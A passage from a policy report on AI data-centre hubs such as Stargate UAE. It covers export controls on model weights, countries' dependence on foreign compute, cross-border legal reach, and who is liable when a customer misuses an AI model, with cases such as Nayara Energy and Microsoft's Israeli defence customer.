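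BIS never enforced the control and removed it on 19 November 2026, along with the rule that extended it to models trained abroad on American chips (National Law Review, 2026). Weights that count as technology would now normally be unlisted items, which need no licence for most destinations but do need one for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and certain military uses. OpenAI could therefore probably copy a frontier model to Abu Dhabi without a licence, unless BIS sent it a letter like Anthropic's.

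No published export rule now appears to set a security standard for model weights in a foreign data centre. BIS can still attach security conditions to chip licences, but the companies on the UAE list no longer need those licences. Apart from G42's promises to the US government, much of the protection depends on the developer. The developer has good reason to guard the weights, its most valuable file, but would not bear all the harm if a foreign state stole them.

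BIS could fill the gap fairly quickly. Mayer Brown suggests it could list models with particular technical features in its temporary category for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, instead of finding out from a letter.

### China's draft

China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

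| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | US rules, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a closed frontier model's weights abroad | Licence, with exceptions | No specific control, but BIS can require a licence by letter | Licence if the model is restricted |
| Answering foreign users' questions | Not covered | Unsettled since June | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Not covered | Generally not covered | Exempt |

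China's distinction is easier for a company to apply. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre but could answer Malaysians' questions from Shanghai. Since distance adds only a fraction of a second to most answers, the draft would give developers a reason to keep their best models at home and serve the world from there. The American approach is almost the reverse. Washington has dropped its specific control on weights and claimed a power over answers, although a thief can keep stolen weights for good and a developer can stop sending answers at any moment.

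### Is it fair for companies to choose?

People in excluded countries have complained for years. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is OpenAI API not supported in certain countries?*, abooodksa2005 (2023) called the exclusion of Saudi Arabia "very weird" and asked why. In other threads that year, users asked about Vietnam and begged OpenAI to "unban" Venezuela.

OpenAI's list of supported countries doesn't include the reasons for omissions. A country can be missing from it because of American sanctions, because its own government restricts foreign services, or because the developer hasn't yet done the legal work. Someone who wants the country added would have to lobby Washington in the first case, the country's government in the second, and the company in the third.

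Anthropic's stated reasons for its ownership rule are strong for a large Chinese technology company that is training its own models, but much weaker for a Chinese-owned shoe factory in Vietnam that wants help with invoices. A developer can reply that it can't reliably tell the two apart, since a company that wants to distil a model can pose as an ordinary business. Limiting the volume of use per account would be one compromise, because distillation needs a huge number of answers and a shoe factory doesn't, although a determined company could spread its questions over many accounts.

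Anthropic also has a commercial interest in barring these companies. One reason it gave was that they could use its models to compete with American and allied companies. That doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a reason for someone outside Anthropic to check which companies the rule bars. When the government cut off Anthropic's own models in June, the company said such decisions should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But its announcement of the ownership rule describes no way for a customer to appeal.

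A business can usually choose its customers, and people refused by one developer can try another. This helps less when only a few developers have comparable models and they exclude many of the same countries.

Published weights avoid the problem, because nobody needs the developer's approval to run them, but running them still takes chips. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. In practice that means two eight-chip machines, which would cost about $197 an hour at the Amazon price that Xia and colleagues used. A bank or a ministry could afford that, but most individuals would need someone to run the model for them.

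The best published models also trail the best closed ones, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Neither drawback matters much when someone is asking about a loan. But removable safeguards are dangerous in a model that can break into power grids, which is why Anthropic gave so few organisations access to Mythos Preview.

When a hub runs a published model, whoever controls the chips chooses the users, rather than the developer. G42 could offer such a model from the same campus to people in countries that OpenAI excludes, and OpenAI would have no say. BIS might still have a say if the customers were Chinese companies using enough of the chips.

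## What do countries that rely on a foreign hub gain and give up?

Kenya, like most countries, has many AI users but no frontier data centre. A foreign hub lets these countries use good models sooner and more cheaply than building their own data centres would. In return, they accept that foreign companies and governments can cut them off, obtain their data, or serve others first.

### Who has the chips

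In October 2023, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted 187 cloud regions run by six large American and Chinese companies in 39 countries. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered the graphics chips that AI needs, and nearly half of those were in China or the United States. The paper used "Compute North" for countries with chips good enough for training, "Compute South" for those whose older chips suit inference better, and "Compute Desert" for countries with none. Under these definitions, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were both Compute Deserts.

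*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by the same team, Zoe Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, counted nine companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. It found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. South Africa was the only African country of the 33, and Brazil the only South American one.

Counting regions understates the gap, because one region may have a few hundred chips and another a hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs and production records, that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving about 18 per cent for everybody else. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investors' newsletter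 that relays Epoch's yearly figures.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the 18 per cent outside the United States and China would be about 3 million. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would be about 2 million, equal to two-thirds of that. The two counts may cover different dates, so the comparison is rough.

Foreign companies can control chips located in the country. Hawkins and colleagues therefore also ask who owns the data centres and who makes the chips. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) estimates that American companies operate 48 per cent, by investment value, of the data centre projects it examined outside the United States.

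### What a hub offers

A Kenyan business can start using a new model as soon as the developer offers it in Kenya. Building a data centre first would take about two years, if the grid could power it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that a one-year delay would cost the owner of a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A country that waited a year for a data centre would also lose what its hospitals and companies could have done with the models in that time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

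The saving in money comes mostly from not paying for idle chips. At Amazon's prices for a machine with eight H100s, a three-year commitment is cheaper than renting by the hour only if the machine is busy for more than

37.56 ÷ 98.32 = 38 per cent

of the time. A country that owns its machines faces a similar calculation, and a small one with quiet nights may fall short of that figure. Customers who pay by the token avoid the problem altogether.

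Relying on a foreign hub also saves a country a large amount of electricity. Kenya's peak demand is a little over 2 GW, so a one-gigawatt site would take nearly half of it. Supply is also unreliable in much of sub-Saharan Africa. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports an average of 87 blackouts a year for countries there, compared with one for North America. The host country also has to supply the hub's cooling water.

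A country that relies on a foreign hub loses the authority that comes with having the data center on its own soil. A government can make AI companies obey its rules if the machines that train or run their models are in its own country, Lehdonvirta told TIME. Kenyan officials can inspect the bank in Nairobi, but they need the host's permission to inspect the machines in Abu Dhabi.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

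The Indian company Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara's staff lost their work email and company data and turned to an Indian company, Rediff, to stay in touch, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

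Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, calling the suspension abrupt and unilateral. It complained that Microsoft was restricting access to data and tools covered by "fully paid-up licences", as quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Microsoft was reportedly complying with the EU sanctions. On 30 July it said it had restored the services and was talking to the EU about keeping them running, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

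According to Thyagarajan in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice, and the judge then let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the trouble recurred. Nayara described the result as a court decision in its favour, but no court decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

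Nayara had a much longer dispute with SAP, a German company whose software it used to run its business. SAP's Indian subsidiary cut off support on 24 July 2025, and the Delhi High Court didn't order it to restore support until 21 September 2026, almost 14 months later. The court found that Indian law governed the contracts, that SAP hadn't properly proved what EU law required, and that most of the contracts didn't say the work had to be done in Germany, according to Legal 500's *Cross-Border Sanctions, Domestic Contracts* (2026). Mint's *SAP India challenges order to restore software services to Nayara Energy* reports that SAP has appealed. In November the appeal judges left the order in force and set the next hearing for 11 January 2027, according to Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper.

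In both disputes, India's court could give orders to local subsidiaries, an option that countries that rely on a hub may not have. If the bank in Nairobi has a contract only with a foreign developer, a Kenyan judge can rule in the bank's favour but can't make anyone in Abu Dhabi switch the service back on.

But the bank could recover faster than Nayara did. Microsoft held Nayara's old messages and files, while a bank that only sends questions to a model keeps its own records and can send the next question to another developer's model. A ministry that had stored its records at the hub and built agents around them would be closer to Nayara's position.

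A customer can also lose a service without being under sanctions. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, three days after launching one of them. The Next Web reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic couldn't tell its customers when the models would return.

### Whose law reaches the data

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress ended it in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The act requires a service provider under American jurisdiction to produce data it possesses or controls, wherever it stores them. If OpenAI stores the Nairobi bank's questions in Abu Dhabi, an American warrant can require it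 to produce them, just as if it stored them in Texas.

Under the act, American officials still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can contest it. A provider can't hand over data it has deleted, so a bank can reduce its exposure by insisting that the developer delete the bank's questions within days instead of months. Encryption helps protect stored files if the customer holds the keys, but in ordinary inference the machine has to process the question unencrypted.

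Moving data to a third country doesn't protect it from American authorities if the operator is American. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data stored in France would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said this had never happened.

Emirati courts and police also have authority over the building and the people who work in it. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The Nairobi woman's question about a loan may therefore fall under Kenyan, Emirati and American law at once.

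Some countries respond with data residency rules, which require certain data to stay at home. The stricter the rules, the less a country can use a foreign hub. Since 2018 India's central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within about a day, so a hub could process a question about an Indian payment but couldn't keep the record. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows transfers abroad with safeguards, but lets a minister require certain kinds of processing to take place on servers in Kenya.

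### Who is served first

In October 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was scarce and in its first year on the market, nine of the 187 cloud regions that Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted offered it. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Export controls explain why no region in China offered it, but not why none in Japan or Britain did. Experts the researchers interviewed thought new chips probably went to North America first, and that American regions had more of any given type. Some regions elsewhere had so few that only a limited number of customers could use them.

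A hub moves the same problem to one site. Cloud companies normally honour reserved capacity before they serve customers who pay as they go. Suppose American companies have reserved 70 of a hub's 100 racks and the host has reserved 20, leaving 10 for all other countries to share. A fault that stops 10 racks, a tenth of the hub's capacity, could leave those countries with none.

The known plans for the UAE and Qatar divide the chips between American companies and the host country's own. The US government originally planned for a fifth of the UAE's chips to go to G42 and the rest to American companies. In the first two Stargate UAE buildings, that split would give G42 the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s and the American companies about 202,000. In Qatar, the state company gets about a third. Neither plan sets aside a share for third countries, which would have to buy from the American companies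 or the host's. There is no known public rule for who would be served first in a shortage in Abu Dhabi.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export and spoken of reaching about four billion people. The company's announcement names no overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE government also wants AI agents working in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. If computing capacity ran short, G42 would find it hard to put a Kenyan bank ahead of an Emirati ministry. A shortage would be more likely if G42's temporary approval to import chips lapsed in April.

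### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Being cut off | Foreign legal reach | Rationing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data centre with American chips | Removes the remote switch for open models; leaves new chips, repairs and closed models | Mostly removed if the operator is domestic | Removed for the capacity it owns |
| Several suppliers | Reduced if they answer to different governments | Remains, and may involve more governments | Reduced, except in a worldwide shortage |
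| Data embassy | Remains | Removes the host's law; American law remains if the operator is American | Remains unless the guest owns the chips |
| Open-weight models | Removes the developer's power to stop the service; leaves the chip owner's | Removed only if they run at home under a domestic operator | Remains |
| Guaranteed-service contract | Reduced in commercial disputes; remains under a government order | Remains | Reduced if it reserves capacity |
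| Regional pool | Reduced | Neighbours' law replaces the distant host's | Remains, but among neighbours |

A national data centre is the most expensive of these. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch estimates for Stargate UAE, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million. American companies sell "sovereign" versions of their products to governments, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence without reducing it. According to CIO Dive's account of the study, Nvidia's offer can make it costly to switch to another chipmaker, and OpenAI's may improve local access without giving the buyer more control over the underlying systems. American export law would still cover the chips.

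Using several suppliers is cheaper, though the customer has to test its software on more than one model and gives up some volume discounts. Brookings (2026) recommends this approach, along with technical standards that make it easier to move work between suppliers, as part of what it calls "managed interdependence". But Nayara had two suppliers, one American and one German, and lost both within days because of the same European sanctions. Only the Indian email company was a real alternative. Using three American developers would likewise give a customer little protection against an order from the US government.

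Estonia has had a data embassy in Luxembourg since 2019. The embassy holds copies of Estonia's core government databases, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state has one yet. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centres on its territory operate under a foreign country's law.

Marks says it is a lot to ask a host to accept sensitive work that it can't see. Estonia's arrangement mainly protects backups. A Kenyan data embassy in Abu Dhabi would need its own chips to run a model privately, and Kenya would pay for them even when they were idle. Diplomatic protection wouldn't keep the chips running if an attack or power failure stopped the campus.

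Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let a country keep a working copy even if the developer stops supporting that country. The country still needs chips and skilled people to run the model.

How well a contract protects a customer depends on its wording. A typical promise of 99.9 per cent availability allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and the usual compensation is a discount on the bill, which may be much smaller than the customer's loss. Legal 500 advises customers to agree in advance which countries' sanctions apply, how much notice the supplier must give, and how they will recover their keys and data. In another Indian case, the Gauhati High Court refused to interfere when a bank declined an Iran-linked payment, because the bank's documents expressly included American and European sanctions. A supplier can write the same clause into an AI contract, or charge more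 for leaving it out.

Neighbouring countries can insure against losing the hub by sharing backup racks. Suppose five East African countries each need 20 racks to keep hospitals and payments running without the hub. If no more than two are likely to lose it at once, they can share 40 racks instead of keeping 100 between them. But an American order that cut off all foreigners from a model would affect all five on the same day, and the shared racks would cover only two-fifths of their needs. Pooling would also save little in normal times, because neighbours are busy at the same hours. The countries would have to agree beforehand on who hosts the racks and whose hospitals get priority.

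### How much independence can a country afford?

In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute argues that no country can be fully self-sufficient in AI, and that frontier systems require billions of dollars of equipment, data and skilled people. This is hard to dispute if self-sufficiency means making everything at home. Even the United States depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make almost all the leading AI chips. A poor country that tried to build the whole supply chain would spend money it needs for clinics and power lines and still have worse models.

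Some argue that a country can buy part of what it needs. Chatham House, a London think tank, says domestic data centres bring partial gains even when foreign firms build them or supply the parts. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a small amount of pooled computing power, enough to make dependence reversible. It warns that if a country has no fallback, others can ignore its rules when they matter most.

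A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose a country wants to keep answering a million essential requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens a second per H100, that takes about 12 chips on average, or 35 if the busiest hour is three times the average. Each copy of an open model with a trillion weights needs two eight-chip machines, so the country would want three copies on six machines to cover that peak. At Amazon's committed price, the six machines would cost about $2 million a year. Machines at home would probably cost more, especially with backup power, but nearly any government could afford them.

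Such a reserve would keep the payment system and the hospitals working while the government negotiated or looked for another supplier, but it couldn't train a frontier model or replace everything people had been using the hub for. The government would have to prepare for the switch by regularly running some real requests on the reserve and keeping its own copies of the data. After switching to Rediff, Nayara's staff could email each other but couldn't get their old emails, which Microsoft still held.

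## Who answers for harm done by a distant customer?

A company in Turkey opens an account with an American AI developer and builds a telephone system on the developer's model, which runs in Abu Dhabi. The system calls people in Portugal, and a synthetic voice posing as their bank's fraud department persuades some of them to move their savings to a "safe" account. One call in 50 succeeds, so 200,000 calls defraud 4,000 people. They lose an average of $500 each, or $2 million in all.

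The fraud needs very little computing power. It would occupy a single H100 for about a week, assuming, for illustration, 3,000 tokens a call and 1,000 tokens a second. The developer would earn $6,000 at $10 per million tokens.

### What each party could see and stop

| Party | What it could know | What it could stop | Law most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish company | Everything | The whole fraud | Turkish and Portuguese criminal law, EU AI Act |
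| Developer | The account and, if it scans or keeps them, the conversations | Every call that uses its model | American law, EU AI Act |
| Cloud operator | That the developer is its tenant, and how busy the machines are | The developer's service, including its honest customers | Emirati law, its home country's law, US export rules |
| Owner of the chips or building | Its tenant, electricity use and heat | The machines or the power | Emirati law, US export rules |
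| Chip supplier | Who bought the chips | Later deliveries and support | US export rules |
| US government | Which companies it approved to receive chips | Later approvals | Very little |

Only the developer and the fraudster could read the calls, but the text alone may not reveal the fraud, because a real bank might also use the model to warn customers about fraud in much the same words. The developer would have to notice that a customer registered as, say, a furniture importer was making thousands of calls in a bank's name.

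Portuguese banks might prevent more of the loss than anyone in Abu Dhabi, because they can see thousands of unusual transfers going to a few new accounts.

### What export law covers

Under the remote access rule, US export law can hold a data centre's owner or operator responsible for a forbidden use of its chips, as National Law Review explains.

The rule doesn't cover the telephone fraud because the Turkish company has no Chinese parent, uses a tiny fraction of the rule's threshold, and isn't engaged in any end use that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists as forbidden. But if a Beijing company rented 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to forecast the weather, the operator would need a licence even though the forecasts harmed nobody.

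When BIS does fine someone, the money goes to the US Treasury, and victims have no claim to it. The most they are likely to gain is better evidence, because suppliers now have to ask data centres how they check their customers.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act fits the case much better. Its *Article 2* covers providers (those that offer an AI system or model under their own name) if they place it on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers (those that use an AI system in their work) if they are in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

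The Turkish company built the calling system and uses it, so it is probably both a provider and a deployer under the EU AI Act. It uses the system's output on people in Portugal. The developer is a provider of a general-purpose model, and the act covers the developer if it sells that model in the EU. The chips' location in Abu Dhabi makes no difference.

The word "used" could cover a great deal. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) notes that the act's introduction refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article doesn't mention intention. The Turkish company meets both tests because it chose Portuguese victims. If the bank in Nairobi sent a customer an AI-written letter and she forwarded it to a lawyer in Lisbon, the bank might meet the article's test but not the introduction's. Courts can use an introduction to interpret an unclear article but not to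 override a clear one, so the bank can't be sure it is outside the act.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out what the authorities have been able to enforce since 2 August. Applied to the telephone fraud, the main duties are:

| Role | Who has it here | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The American developer | Document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most advanced models, also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
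| Provider of an AI system | The Turkish company | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and mark generated audio so that software can detect it |
| Deployer | The Turkish company | Label deepfakes, such as a copy of a real bank manager's voice |
| Any of them | Both companies | Stay away from banned practices, including manipulation that causes serious harm |

These duties give the authorities more grounds for punishing the Turkish company, but they would not prevent the calls, because a fraudster won't announce that the supposed bank clerk is a machine. They would be more useful if the developer sold a ready-made telephone agent, because the developer would then be the provider of the whole system and would have to build the announcement in.

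The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many that assess people for loans, don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law moved their start from August to 2027 and 2028. If a foreign lender's model unfairly turned down Portuguese applicants, those duties would not yet protect them.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer's model. It can demand documents, test the model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, which is a strong reason to cooperate. But one fraud by a customer doesn't prove that the developer neglected its duties. The AI Office may also struggle to investigate many such cases. Lawfare's *How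 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staff and budget inadequate.

Portugal's own authorities would deal with the Turkish company and would have trouble collecting a fine from a business with no assets in the EU.

The cloud operator and the building's owner have no obvious role under the act. The law firm Freshfields describes "distributor" as a catch-all for other parties in the supply chain, but says the category applies only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models. A data centre that only runs the developer's model would probably not count as a distributor.

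If the 4,000 victims lived in Kenya, the Turkish company would fall outside the act as well. The act gives Kenyans no rights, but it might still give them some protection, because the developer sells in Europe and would still have to manage its model's risks.

### Getting the money back

Police in the host country, the UAE, can enter the building that houses the machines, and Emirati courts can order people there to hand over records. Using computers in the UAE to commit fraud could be a crime under Emirati law. But the fraudster and the victims are all elsewhere, so a prosecutor in Abu Dhabi has little reason to prioritize the case. The machines may also hold no trace of a call after it ends.

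The victims could sue for compensation instead. A Portuguese court would probably accept a claim against the Turkish company, since the loss happened in Portugal. To collect, the victims would need a Turkish court to recognise the judgment, and the company might have emptied its accounts by then.

The developer can pay damages but is harder to sue successfully. An American judge can decline a case brought by foreigners if another country's courts are better placed to hear it. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that doing so could have prevented the loss. Courts are often reluctant to hold one company responsible for another's crime unless the crime was foreseeable.

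The victims would also have to prove that the calls came from this model. They might have a recording of a voice, but the developer holds the records that link it to an account. US law lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask an American court to order a US company to produce evidence, but the victims would first have to work out which developer to ask. Deleting records quickly protects the Nairobi bank's customers from foreign warrants, but it would also protect the fraudster. If the developer deletes them after 30 days, the victims would probably be too late.

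From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and make it easier to obtain evidence from its maker. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost to fraud. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to ease the burden of proof in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Few people would hire a lawyer over $500. A consumer association could bring one claim for all 4,000, but it would still have to prove a breach and find a defendant that could pay.

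### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

In one case, the parties were spread over several countries. Microsoft, an American company, had an Israeli military customer that stored data in the Netherlands and Ireland. The customer had reportedly recorded the calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft (2025) first investigated in response to earlier reports about the war in Gaza. In May 2025 it said it had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

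On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager* (2026). Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

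According to the documents, the Israeli military stored 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure, which press accounts convert to 200 million hours of audio. That conversion implies 128 kilobits a second, roughly ten times what a mobile phone call needs, so the number of hours is only a rough estimate. It was unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

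Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

The investigators relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files, which the company treats as private. Microsoft could tell how much storage the ministry used and where, but not whether a particular file held a phone call. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

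Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters did. According to Tech Times, the inquiry found that managers of the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about how defence customers used Azure, and the head of the subsidiary left in 2026. Microsoft's public summary mentions no departures. When it closed the inquiry in June, the company promised stricter reviews of contracts with security agencies and changes to its oversight of employees with security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). A hub in the Gulf could have the same problem if local staff held Emirati clearances that stopped them from telling an American head office what they had seen.

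The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid said Microsoft was still supplying the Israeli military and was scapegoating a few people, according to Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch*. The digital rights group EFF said Microsoft had shown that a cloud company can suspend services and investigate, and urged Google and Amazon to do the same. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* called the steps extremely meaningful but noted that outside journalism had prompted them, rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing. That understates the insiders' role, since the journalists depended on them.

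The Israeli military has disputed accounts of automated killing and says its AI systems only help analysts, who make the decisions. A government customer could object that Microsoft cut off a security service because of files it had never read. But Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it had found enough evidence to stop supplying the service without needing to establish that a crime had taken place.

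The cut-off may have had little effect on the surveillance. According to The Decoder, the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after The Guardian's report, and sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon. The defence ministry has since moved much of its other computing to Amazon and Google, which agreed to build data centres in Israel partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Stopping the use takes several suppliers acting together, because each can end only its own involvement.

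The AI Act would have been little help, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Data protection law was more useful to critics. Microsoft has European companies and data centres, and campaigners complained to Ireland's data regulator. Campaigners would have had much less chance of involving a European regulator if an Emirati company had stored the same recordings in Abu Dhabi.

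### Who should be responsible?

The Turkish company is plainly to blame, but it may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The argument is over who should bear the loss in that case.

One answer is the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Among the companies behind the AI service in the telephone fraud, that is probably the developer, because it can compare the calls with the account and close the account in seconds.

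A developer that is liable only for what it knows has a reason not to check how customers use its service. Making it liable for what reasonable checks would have found removes that reason, though honest customers would lose some privacy. Who answers for the harm also depends on the type of service. If the Turkish company rented a machine and ran a published model on it, the developer would see nothing, and the cloud operator would know little more than the company's name. In Microsoft's case, headquarters could see the storage bill and its Israeli managers may have known what the storage was for, but only the customer could be sure how it was used.

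Others would require whoever profits to pay. If a developer earned $6,000 from the fraud, handing over all of it would cover only 0.3 per cent of the victims' $2 million in losses. Covering the full amount would take more than 300 times what the developer earned. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the developer can spread the cost. If one in 10,000 customers of this size committed such a fraud, the developer would earn $60 million from the whole group, and compensation would take about 3 per cent of it. The developer could raise its prices slightly or buy insurance. It could also refuse customers from countries it considered risky, in which case honest Turkish companies would lose the service.

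Profit is a poor guide to who else in the chain should be liable. Nvidia made far more from the chips than the developer made from this customer, but making Nvidia pay wouldn't stop any calls, because Nvidia can't see them.

The last party that might answer for the harm is the United States, which chose who could receive advanced chips in the UAE and could have demanded better checks in return. But the fraud needed only one chip for a week, and no plausible export policy would have kept the Turkish company from getting that, since it could have used a chip in Europe. American law also bars most claims against the government over policy decisions or over harm that happens abroad.

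The case for holding Washington responsible is much stronger when it approves the user directly. Emirati government agencies can import advanced chips without a licence, and their record of targeting dissidents was public before BIS approved them. If one of them used the chips to track down critics abroad, American officials couldn't claim that they didn't know who the customer was.

The developer should answer for the telephone fraud, since it can both detect the calls and spread the cost. It should have to compensate victims when reasonable checks would have caught the customer. When a customer rents machines and runs its own model on them, the cloud operator should at least have to know who the customer is and act on a credible warning.

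### Agreeing in advance

Microsoft tried to settle some of these questions by contract when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They consulted the American and Emirati governments, but no government was a party to the agreement, despite its name. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks (Microsoft, 2025).

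Microsoft and G42 haven't published the terms of their deal, but Microsoft executives described some of them to Reuters (*Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today, 2024). G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese companies train models with it. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries, so it wouldn't have to win in an Emirati court. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress hadn't received a full briefing and doubted that the safeguards were adequate.

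Even when a company appears to keep promises like these, it can be hard to tell whether it has. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, but a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls G42, took over those stakes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The strongest pressure on G42 is probably the prospect of losing future chip deliveries, rather than the penalties.

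If the Turkish company had been a G42 customer and G42 had failed to check it, Microsoft might collect a penalty. The people in Portugal would get nothing because they aren't parties to the contract, and they couldn't find out whether G42 had broken it. The US and UAE governments made their own AI agreement in May 2025, but its published aims are to cooperate and protect American technology, not to provide compensation.

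The UAE already accepts a fuller arrangement for its Barakah nuclear plant. Under the liability treaties it has joined, victims of an accident can claim against the plant's operator without proving it was careless. The treaties also determine which country's courts hear the claims, require the operator to have insurance or other funds, and let the state cap the operator's liability.

Governments could direct claims over AI misuse to one party in the same way and require it to keep enough records to trace a call. Choosing the operator as that party would make less sense for AI. The operator at Barakah runs the reactor, but a data centre's operator may know almost nothing about what its tenants' customers are doing, so the claims should usually go to the developer. An agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi alone would also leave out Portugal and Turkey, unless the two governments opened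 it to victims everywhere.

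## How can anyone check who is using the chips?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't enforce a limit on Chinese tenants unless someone can identify them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, split verification into three questions: is the chip where it should be, who is the customer, and what is the computation for? Answering one doesn't answer the others, since a chip can be in the right building in Abu Dhabi and still be rented by a company whose owner is in Beijing.

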